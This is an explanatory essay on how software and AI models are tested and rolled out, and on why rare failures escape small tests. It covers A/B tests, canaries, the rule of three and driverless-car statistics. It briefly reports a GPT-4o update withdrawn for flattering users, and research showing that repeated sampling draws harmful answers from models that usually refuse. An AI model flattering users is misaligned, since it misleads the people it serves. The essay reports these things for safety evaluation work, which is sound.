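# Metric-Driven Engineering and Failures That Cannot Be Observed in Advance

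## How metric-driven engineering works and what it assumes

Metric-driven engineering is a way of developing software in which a company decides whether to keep a change by measuring its effects. Engineers try a new version on a limited number of users and compare a few metrics (quantities the company measures routinely) with those of the old version. They release the new version more widely if the metrics hold up and withdraw it if they do not. Search engines and online shops have worked this way for about two decades, and AI laboratories now release language models in much the same way. The approach depends on engineers seeing a failure while it is still small. A failure that nobody can see before it happens may embarrass an online shop for a week, but it matters much more for a system whose failures could be very large.

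### One change, from first test to postmortem

Suppose 5% of visitors to an online shop buy something, and the shop's engineers have written a new search-ranking program that they hope will raise that share.

They begin with an offline evaluation, which tests the change on a fixed set of tasks before any user sees it. For example, they might run ten thousand old searches through the new program and check whether the product each customer eventually bought now appears nearer the top. This is cheap and quick. But position in a list is only a proxy, a metric used in place of something harder to measure. In this case, the harder thing to measure is whether people will find what they want and pay for it.

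If the offline results look good, the shop runs an A/B test, a randomised experiment that gives two versions of a product to two groups of users and compares a metric. Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009) emphasise random assignment in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*. When chance alone decides who gets which version, the change is the only consistent difference between the groups, so a difference in the metric larger than chance would produce must come from the change. The paper also shows why the two versions should be tested at the same time. In one test on Microsoft's property site, the new version beat the old by about 2% in each of two weeks. If the team had compared the new version's second week with the old version's first, the advantage would have looked like 11%, because visitors behaved differently from one week to the next.

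After a version wins its A/B test, the company releases it to a small share of users or machines, then widens the release if the metrics stay healthy. Engineers often call this staged rollout "canarying". The A/B test checks whether the new version is better, while the rollout checks whether it breaks anything. *Canary Release*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, allows days for an A/B test but only minutes or hours for a rollout.

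Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running large services, gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If that version receives only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail. This affects fewer users than a full release would, but engineers can miss a 1% error rate among the errors that a large service produces anyway, so they have to chart the new version's errors separately from the old one's.

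That charting is part of monitoring, the continuous measurement of a running service with alarms for bad values. Google advises teams to judge a rollout by perhaps a dozen metrics at most, because somebody must decide what counts as acceptable for each. Limits that are too strict set off false alarms until engineers start to ignore them, and limits that are too loose let a bad release through.

When an alarm turns out to be real, the engineers roll back the release, which means restoring the previous version. Some companies automate this. The chat company IMVU pioneered a system that monitors business metrics and reverses a release if they worsen by a statistically significant amount. Afterwards the team writes a postmortem, an account of the incident, its causes and the changes made in response. If the shop's new ranking had hidden every product with an accented letter in its name, the team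 would add searches for such products to the offline evaluation that the next release must pass, and perhaps add a new alarm to the rollout.

The loop is useful because staged rollouts cover releases of new code and new configurations, which is where most incidents start in Google's experience. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports the navigation company Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Other defences would have to handle the remaining three quarters.

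### The same steps in an AI laboratory

A language model goes through a version of this process. The fullest public description is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem on a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within days because it flattered users.

OpenAI starts with offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Staff who know the intended behaviour well then talk to the model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", which it uses to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. Next, OpenAI runs safety evaluations. In 2025 the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, while evaluations of deception and hallucination (confidently making things up) served more to track progress. OpenAI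 also checks whether its most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has people red-team them by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. It then gives the candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Finally, it rolls out the model and monitors it, and can roll it back if necessary.

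The laboratory differs from the shop in two ways. First, Google's engineers want each release to contain a small, self-contained change so that they can trace a fault and reverse it easily, whereas a model update typically combines many adjustments to training. Second, a web server attaches an error code to a failed request, which makes a nearly ideal metric. A bad answer from a language model looks like any other answer unless a user objects or somebody has already written an evaluation for that kind of failure. The laboratory therefore relies more heavily on proxies than the shop does.

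The first stage of the rollout now often takes place inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a sequence of research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), closely monitored internal deployment, external deployment, and then incident response. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of one model had revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed. In response, the company paused access, built new evaluations, and then restored limited access.

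### How many users an A/B test needs

How large does the sample have to be? For a comparison of two rates the answer follows from two conventions and a little algebra.

The old purchase rate is p₁ and the hoped-for new rate is p₂. Each visitor either buys or does not, so the variance of a single visitor's outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the purchase rate. With n visitors in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' rates is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n). This is how much the measured difference typically varies by chance.

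The convention of 5% significance tells the company to accept a difference as real only if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A change with no effect at all would cross that line by luck in 5% of tests. The convention of 80% power adds that a real improvement of the hoped-for size should cross the line four times in five. On the bell curve, 80% of outcomes lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre, so the true difference has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, and solving for n gives:

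n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) derives a shorter version by treating the two variances as equal and rounding up. This gives n = 16σ²/δ², where σ² is the variance and δ is the difference to detect.

Suppose the shop hopes to raise its rate from 5% to 5.25%. The variances are 0.0475 and about 0.0497, which sum to 0.0972, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.0025², or 0.00000625. The formula gives about 122,000 visitors in each group, or 244,000 in total. Tests usually last about two weeks, according to Ron Kohavi, who started Microsoft's experimentation platform and later worked on search at Airbnb (Kohavi 2024, *The Imperfections of A/B Testing*). The shop would need about 17,000 new visitors a day to finish in that time.

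*Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) counts a rise from 5% to 5.25% as a large win, since it is a relative gain of 5% in a field where most gains are under 1%. Smaller gains are harder to detect because the difference is squared in the formula. Detecting a relative gain of 1%, from 5% to 5.05%, takes about three million visitors per group.

Statistically significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate effects, because only a very large measured difference can reach significance in a small sample. An academic study of 919 website visits found that rounding the corners of buttons and other page elements raised clicks by 55%. When Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three commercial websites, with roughly two to three million users each, they measured gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

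### The case for experiments over opinions

Companies go to this much trouble over a ranking program because their experts turned out to be poor judges of their own ideas. Kohavi and colleagues found in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft built and tested improved the metric they were designed to improve. Another third made no significant difference, and the remaining third did harm. Amazon's success rate was also below half, even though it made a practice of testing every new feature, not just the ones its teams doubted.

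Later figures are lower still. In 2022, Kohavi and colleagues collected success rates of 15% at Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. The companies count success in different ways, so these figures are rough.

The Microsoft team also tested experts' predictions directly. It offered a polo shirt to any colleague who could correctly predict the results of six out of eight A/B tests. Each test had three possible outcomes: one version wins, the other wins, or there is no significant difference. More than 200 people entered and nobody won. The average was 2.3 correct answers, while random guessing would have averaged about 2.7.

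Managers can fail to recognize good ideas. In 2012, a Microsoft employee proposed a different way of displaying ad headlines on Bing, and managers left it as a low priority for more than six months, according to a *Harvard Business Review* account reproduced by GoodUI, a site that catalogues A/B tests. An engineer finally tried the idea in a simple experiment, and within hours revenue was high enough to trigger an alarm for results that seemed too good to be true. The change raised revenue by 12%, and Kohavi calls the test the most successful experiment in Bing's history.

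Experiments also catch harm that nobody would otherwise notice. Microsoft's marketing staff expected extra offers on the MSN home page to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day. A 12-day test on 5% of American users showed that the offers reduced clicks and page views by 0.35%. The lost clicks were worth more than the offers would bring in, so the company dropped the plan. A graph of daily traffic would not have revealed so small a fall. Even large losses can go unnoticed without a control group. When Office Online replaced a yes-or-no rating with five stars, it lost over 80% of its responses, and finding, analysing and replacing the bad version took eight months.

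The method has its own error rate. If 100 of 1,000 ideas really work, which is about the median success rate, tests with 80% power will detect 80 of them. Of the 900 ideas that do nothing, 2.5%, or 22 or 23, will look like improvements by chance. So more than a fifth of the apparent winners have no effect. Companies can repeat winning tests or, as Airbnb's search team did, require stronger evidence.

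Kohavi dismisses most complaints about A/B testing as complaints about doing it badly, but accepts a few as valid, including that effects may change over the long term and that choosing the right metric is hard. He adds that he often repeated tests of features whose benefits he expected to fade, and that this worry usually proved overblown. These repeated tests are useful evidence about whether gains last, but have little bearing on a harm that has not yet begun when the test ends.

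### Failure as a budget

A company that releases software constantly will break things, so it needs a rule for how much breakage to accept. Site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for keeping large services running, provides one. Google's *Embracing Risk* starts by observing that perfect reliability is a waste of money. Someone using a smartphone that works 99% of the time cannot tell whether a service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. The extra reliability may also cost more than it earns. For a service with $1 million in revenue, where every request is worth the same amount, moving from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900.

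At Google, product managers set a service level objective, a target for the share of requests that should succeed in a quarter. The error budget is the difference between that target and 100%. With a target of 99.999%, the budget is 0.001% of requests, and an incident that fails 0.0002% of them uses a fifth of it. Developers may keep releasing while some budget remains. Once it runs out, releases stop temporarily and engineers work on making the system more resilient. Developers therefore have their own reason to be careful, because failures can delay their next launch. Google also tries not to exceed the target by a wide margin, which it views as a sign of missed chances to add features.

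Together, the error budget and the staged rollout make it practical for engineers to find out whether a new version works by releasing it. On a service with a 99.9% target and steady traffic, a version that fails 20% of requests would use up a whole quarter's budget in about 11 hours if everybody received it. If only 5% of traffic went to that version, it would take nine days.

The bookkeeping counts every failed request equally and adds them up. Google concedes that this is an approximation, since turning away a new customer is worse than failing once to check for email in the background.

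### Four conditions

The loop can deal with a failure that occurs in the sample and within the test period, affects something the company measures, and leaves the company able to try again. Ordinary software faults usually meet all four conditions, which is why the loop has a good record.

Rare failures do not meet the sample condition. The 122,000 visitors who see the shop's new ranking will most likely include no one affected by a fault that occurs for one person in a million. A common fault can also fall outside the sample if it affects only machines, users or circumstances that the test did not include. Google gives the example of performance defects, which typically appear only under heavy load, so a rollout at a quiet hour would probably miss them.

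A test cannot detect harms that appear only after it ends. A harm that builds up over a year of use will not show up in a two-week A/B test, let alone a one-hour rollout. Neither will a latent fault, which is a defect in a running system that has no effect until some condition triggers it. Frequent releases make this worse. If a team ships a new version every day and follows Google's advice to run one canary at a time, it cannot watch each version for a week before the next arrives.

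Some harms do not show up in any metric. Google lists dissatisfaction, harm and loss of trust among the possible effects of a service failure, but notes that some effects are very hard to measure and settles on tracking unplanned downtime. That seems sensible for most services, but it means a release can damage trust while every server stays up and every metric looks normal. A proxy metric can even improve because of the harm. If a shop counts purchases and ignores returns, a ranking that promotes shoddy goods will look like a success.

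A company can still learn, though late, from a failure that breaks only the conditions on sample, period or measurement. Office Online, for example, fixed its ratings after a bad eight months. An irreversible failure breaks the condition on cost, and learning from it late has no value because the company cannot return to the earlier state and try again. Google gives the example of a contacts application. Engineers would fix a failure to load profile pictures while the service runs, but if the application shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down, because the exposure could destroy users' trust. Rolling back to the old program would not undo the exposure. A small rollout can also cause a large loss, since a single faulty machine with access to the whole database could leak all of it. Google notes that its calculation of what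 a canary puts at risk leaves out incidents such as data leaks. Whether advanced AI could fail in a way that rules out a second attempt is the main point in dispute over iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive models to the public partly to learn from their use how to make the next ones safe.

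## How much testing it takes to see a rare failure

A test can reveal only the failures that happen while it runs. This hardly matters for common faults, since a few thousand users will run into them within hours. For rare faults, the sample size limits what engineers can learn from a test that finds no failures, and they can calculate that limit with simple algebra.

### The rule of three

Suppose engineers run a program n times and it never fails. Call the true chance of failure on each run p. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, such a record would be very unlikely, so the engineers can rule out large values. By convention they rule out any p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains solves:

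(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons, who may otherwise call an operation safe because no patient has died yet. They take the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and advise using it when n is above 30. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can be 95% confident only that the risk of death is below 3%.

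The online shop showed the new ranking to 122,000 visitors in its A/B test. If none of them encountered a particular fault, that fault could still affect one visitor in 41,000. A fault that affects one visitor in a million has only an 11% chance of appearing even once in the test. To raise that chance to 95%, the shop would need three million visitors.

How much this matters depends on the size of the service. At the shop, with 17,000 visitors a day, a one-in-a-million fault would occur about once every two months. At a service with a billion requests a day, it would occur about a thousand times a day, starting within minutes of a full release. Large companies can therefore learn about rare faults quickly, as long as one of their metrics detects the fault and the first few hundred cases do no lasting harm.

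The rule rests on two assumptions. One is that the runs are independent, because the calculation multiplies (1 − p) by itself n times. If 3,000 people make 100 requests each, and a fault depends on the make of phone, each person's requests succeed or fail together, so the test contains something like 3,000 trials instead of 300,000. The upper limit on the share of people affected is then one in 1,000, a hundred times higher than the limit from 300,000 independent requests.

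The other assumption is that p stays the same after the test. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to convert a result from one environment to another. Changing the program also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, since a fix can introduce a new fault.

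### Rare harms in A/B tests

An A/B test needs even more data, because it has to tell two small rates apart. Suppose the old version of a product harms 1 user in 100,000 and the new version harms 2. At rates this low, the variance of each user's outcome is practically equal to the rate itself, so the sample-size formula for A/B tests becomes:

n = 7.84 × (0.00001 + 0.00002) / 0.00001² ≈ 2,350,000 users per group

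The shop would need about nine months of traffic to fill both groups. By then it would expect roughly 24 cases of harm with the old version and 47 with the new. Although the test would include millions of users, nearly all of its information would come from those 70 or so cases.

The shop's real test had 122,000 visitors per group, so the expected number of cases is 1.2 with the old version and 2.4 with the new. In 36% of such tests, the more harmful new version would produce no more cases than the old one. The difference would be statistically significant in fewer than one test in ten.

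A finding of "no significant difference" therefore gives almost no information about this harm. Suppose the test found one case in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from about 1/78 to 78, so the result would be compatible with the new version being dozens of times more dangerous. Drug trials have the same weakness. INHN's *Potential sampling error in an RCT* warns that a trial without enough statistical power can fail to show that a drug causes a side effect even when it does.

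If the company released the product to 100 million users, the doubling would harm an extra 1,000 people, and a properly run two-week experiment would probably not have detected it.

### Testing to one failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced an extreme version of this problem decades ago. A critical system on a civil airliner is usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁹) hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

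By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate, or about 342,000 years with a single copy of the system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

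Extrapolating from how fast a program improves as engineers fix its faults would still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% at the first stage to 0.08% at the sixth. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the data fairly well. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs per second. For the other five programs, the testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

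Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause failures most often get found and removed first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In one command-and-control system, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite a study of large software systems by E. N. Adams, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. After enough fixes, another fix may be as likely to make a large system worse as better.

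Another possible shortcut is redundancy. Three teams could write the same program separately and let the three versions vote on each answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Engineers could confirm the one-in-a-million rate by testing and use it to calculate how often two versions would fail together.

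But independence is hard to justify for software. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so if one team gets an input wrong, the others are more likely to get it wrong too. Testing is also a poor way to check for independence. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions could run for 100 years without a shared failure even if their rate of shared failure were some 300 times what the independence calculation implies.

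Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for programs that rarely receive input. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could reach the target in 16 days. This does not help with aircraft, because flight-control software handles at least ten inputs a second. Testing also requires checking each answer, which can take longer than running the program.

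### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini asked instead how likely a program is to run for another t hours without failing if it has already run for t₀ hours without a failure. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence.

Suppose the engineers know nothing at the start and treat every failure rate λ as equally likely. A program with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after a clean run the engineers give each rate that much weight. They then average the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over all the weighted rates:

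∫e^(−λ(t₀ + t)) dλ ÷ ∫e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure gives even odds of another thousand. It gives one chance in 11 of another 10,000 hours, and about one in a million of another billion. Engineers with no other evidence would need a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of another billion.

Engineers have evidence besides testing, and Littlewood and Strigini's formula allows for prior belief of any strength. But the result then depends almost entirely on that belief. In one of their examples, engineers who test for 1,000 hours and want even odds of a million hours without failure essentially have to believe in the million hours before they begin.

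That belief would need its own justification, and a good track record supports it less than one might expect. If engineers start with no opinion about a development method, and all n of its products so far have been reliable enough, the chance that the next one will be too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system falls short.

Littlewood and Strigini's argument is about what anyone can know beforehand, so extremely reliable software may still exist. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but engineers learned how reliable the switches were from many copies in long use. One response is to rely less on the software. British guidelines for nuclear power at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software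 would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

### Driverless cars and the human death rate

Driverless cars make a good test of these formulas because there are detailed figures for both human and machine drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. With p = 0.0000000109, the zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles, which is how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

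Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. When researchers count x events, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the count. For a margin of 20%, they need 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer. Kalra and Paddock conclude that companies cannot demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars to the public.

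A fleet of more than a hundred cars would cover the miles faster. According to a message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads means releasing them, and the public would bear the risk while the evidence was being collected. In the same thread, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini's defence of the RAND conclusion, which is that anyone who relies only on accident-free driving has to wait a long time. Strigini also mentions the assumption that neither the car nor the way people use it changes in the meantime.

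The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about as many as the zero-failure calculation requires. But the formula applies only if there were no deaths, and there were at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit the back of a driverless Waymo that had stopped for a red light. The six-car pileup killed one person and injured five, according to SegmentFault, a website for programmers. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025), another vehicle then hit and killed the motorcyclist and drove away.

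According to these accounts, neither Waymo caused the crash it was in. The crashes still count, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which one driver did nothing wrong. Waymo does not publish a separate number of fatal crashes, but its percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 for human drivers. At most three crashes in its data were therefore fatal.

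The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, extends the rule of three to this case. If μ is the expected number of events, the chance of seeing two or fewer is e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2). Setting that chance equal to 0.05 gives μ = 6.30, compared with 3.00 for a record with no events.

| Fatal crashes seen | 95% upper bound on the expected number | Upper bound per 100 million miles, after 271.3 million miles | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.09 |
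|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.86 | 711 million |

With two fatal crashes, the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from far below the human one to about twice it. The comparison is rough because the human figure counts deaths on all American roads, including freeways, while the Waymo figure counts fatal crashes involving one of its cars. It is also somewhat unfavorable to Waymo, because when two human drivers collide and one dies, the human figure spreads that death over the miles of both cars. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

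A small count can also make a system look safer than it is. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where typical drivers would have had about 1.2. But typical drivers would also have no such crashes over that distance 30% of the time.

### A good average with rare situations missing

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are much more common. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,024 that human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same kinds of streets. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives a count of 183 a margin of error of about 15%, so chance cannot explain a gap of this size.

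An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, gives a similar figure. The study, reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin its overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample there was small.

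The main doubt about the average is whether it describes Waymo's current cars. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool versions when they study safety technology, that recent miles make up most of its total, and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes in each part for a useful comparison. Both are right, because Waymo does not drive enough miles to collect a large sample before its system changes.

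The average also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them for a statistical comparison. It began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. It paused them nationwide in May 2026 after incidents around construction zones, made corrections, and gradually resumed them from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere for the second time that year.

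Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the recent incidents and that its cars hit nothing. The incidents do not contradict the 82% figure, which is an average over city streets. Such an average weights each situation by its share of the miles, so freeway construction closures don't count toward it. Even if Waymo had included freeways, the number of injuries would be the same, because the cars that entered a closed lane didn't hit anything. The November incidents also suggest that the corrections after May had not solved the problem, though the cars had been back on freeways for more than three months. Before it lifts the ban, California wants Waymo to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A lower average crash rate would not be enough to show that.

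### When the largest loss outweighs the rest

The damage each failure does matters as much as how often failures happen. In a fleet of 10,000 machines, one of Adams's once-in-5,000-years faults would appear about twice a year. If it does no more damage than any other crash, the company can reasonably ignore it and work on faults that appear every day. An error budget also treats failures as equally damaging, because it counts every failed request equally.

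The assumption fails when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large losses make up most of the total. Suppose routine incidents cost a company $1,000 a day, and there is also a 1 in 5,000 chance each day of an incident that costs $50 million. The possibility of the large incident adds $50,000,000 / 5,000 = $10,000 to the expected daily loss, for a total of $11,000.

No 1,000-day record can give an average close to the true loss of $11,000 a day. The company has an 82% chance of getting through its first 1,000 days without the large incident, in which case its average recorded loss will be $1,000 a day. If the incident happens once, the average will be $51,000.

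Suppose a safeguard costing $3,000 a day would prevent the large incident. It is worth buying because it removes an expected loss of $10,000 a day. But after 1,000 quiet days, the safeguard appears to cost three times as much as all the incidents on record. A manager who goes by the records will cancel it, and the decision will probably seem right for the next few hundred days because the large incident is unlikely to happen in that time.

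Correcting the estimate with the rule of three makes it far too high. After 1,000 days without the large incident, the upper bound on its daily chance is 3 in 1,000. Multiplying that by $50 million gives $150,000 a day, which is 15 times the true figure and would justify some very wasteful safeguards. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using such upper bounds in later decisions and recommends a prior built from all the available information, together with the full range of uncertainty. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when the bounds for several hazards are added up. A better estimate needs evidence from outside the company's own loss records, such as other companies' accidents or an analysis of how the system could fail.

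In this example the company knows how large the worst loss can be. Suppose instead that it loses $1,000 every day, $10,000 every ten days, $100,000 every hundred days, and so on without limit. Each size of loss adds another $1,000 to the daily average. After 1,000 days the company will typically have seen four sizes, for an average of about $4,000 a day. After 100,000 days it will typically have seen six, for an average of about $6,000. The average keeps rising as long as the company keeps records, and each new size of loss is ten times as large as any before it.

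## Forecasting rare AI failures from small tests

Safety tests of language models usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while the released models answer billions a day. By the rule of three, a model that passes all 1,000 queries in a test could still fail on 3 in 1,000, or three million times a day at a billion daily queries. Researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each query, so that even a test with no failures gives some idea of how often the model will fail after release.

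### A probability for each query

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to probabilities it calculates. The same query can therefore get a refusal once and a harmful answer another time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it makes the model produce a specified bad output. A pass-or-fail test draws only one answer per query, so it can't measure this probability. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a million will nearly always both pass, although the first is 10,000 times more likely to produce the bad output.

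When a model appears to answer a harmful request safely, repeated sampling often turns up a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' refusals. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

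Measuring very small probabilities by repeated sampling takes too many samples to be practical. If the bad output is one particular sentence, the researcher can instead feed the query and the sentence to the model together and multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentence's tokens. This takes a single run and works even for probabilities far below one in a billion, but the result doesn't include the probability of other wordings of the same dangerous answer.

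### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, use these probabilities to forecast how dangerous the worst query in a much larger deployment will be. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher p gives a higher score. The inner logarithm spreads out probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude. The outer one stretches the scale so that every extrapolated score, however high, corresponds to a probability below 1.

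Next, they rank the test queries by score and look at the share of queries S(ψ) that score above ψ. They assume that for high scores the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the largest of many draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail has this shape. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test.

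Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Substituting this into the line gives:

−ln n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The paper prints the last line with a minus sign in front of b, which does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the same method and gives the formula with a plus sign. To forecast failures in a large deployment, the researcher puts in a large n and converts the score back into a probability.

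Under the formula, each tenfold increase in n raises the score by the same amount and therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In an invented example, a test of 1,000 queries finds that the one-in-100 query has p = 10⁻⁸ and the one-in-1,000 query has p = 10⁻⁶, so −ln p falls by a quarter, from 18.4 to 13.8. If the line continues, −ln p will fall by a quarter of its current value with every further factor of ten.

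| How rare the query is | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 18.4 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 10.4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 7.8 | 1 in 2,400, or about 4 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 5.8 | 1 in 340 |
| 1 in a billion (forecast) | 2.5 | 1 in 12 |

Adding up the probabilities along this curve gives about 30 harmful answers per billion queries. A pass-or-fail test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 queries would find a harmful answer in only about one of every 33,000 runs. Scoring the same 1,000 queries by the probability of a harmful answer is enough to produce the forecast, provided that the line continues.

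Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the line. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each of the n queries once. They found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

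### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries asking for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the elicitation probability of a specific harmful sentence in four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base versions of both, which had not had safety training. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries as the test and between 10,000 and 90,000 others to represent deployment, then compared the forecast with the actual elicitation probability of the worst deployment query.

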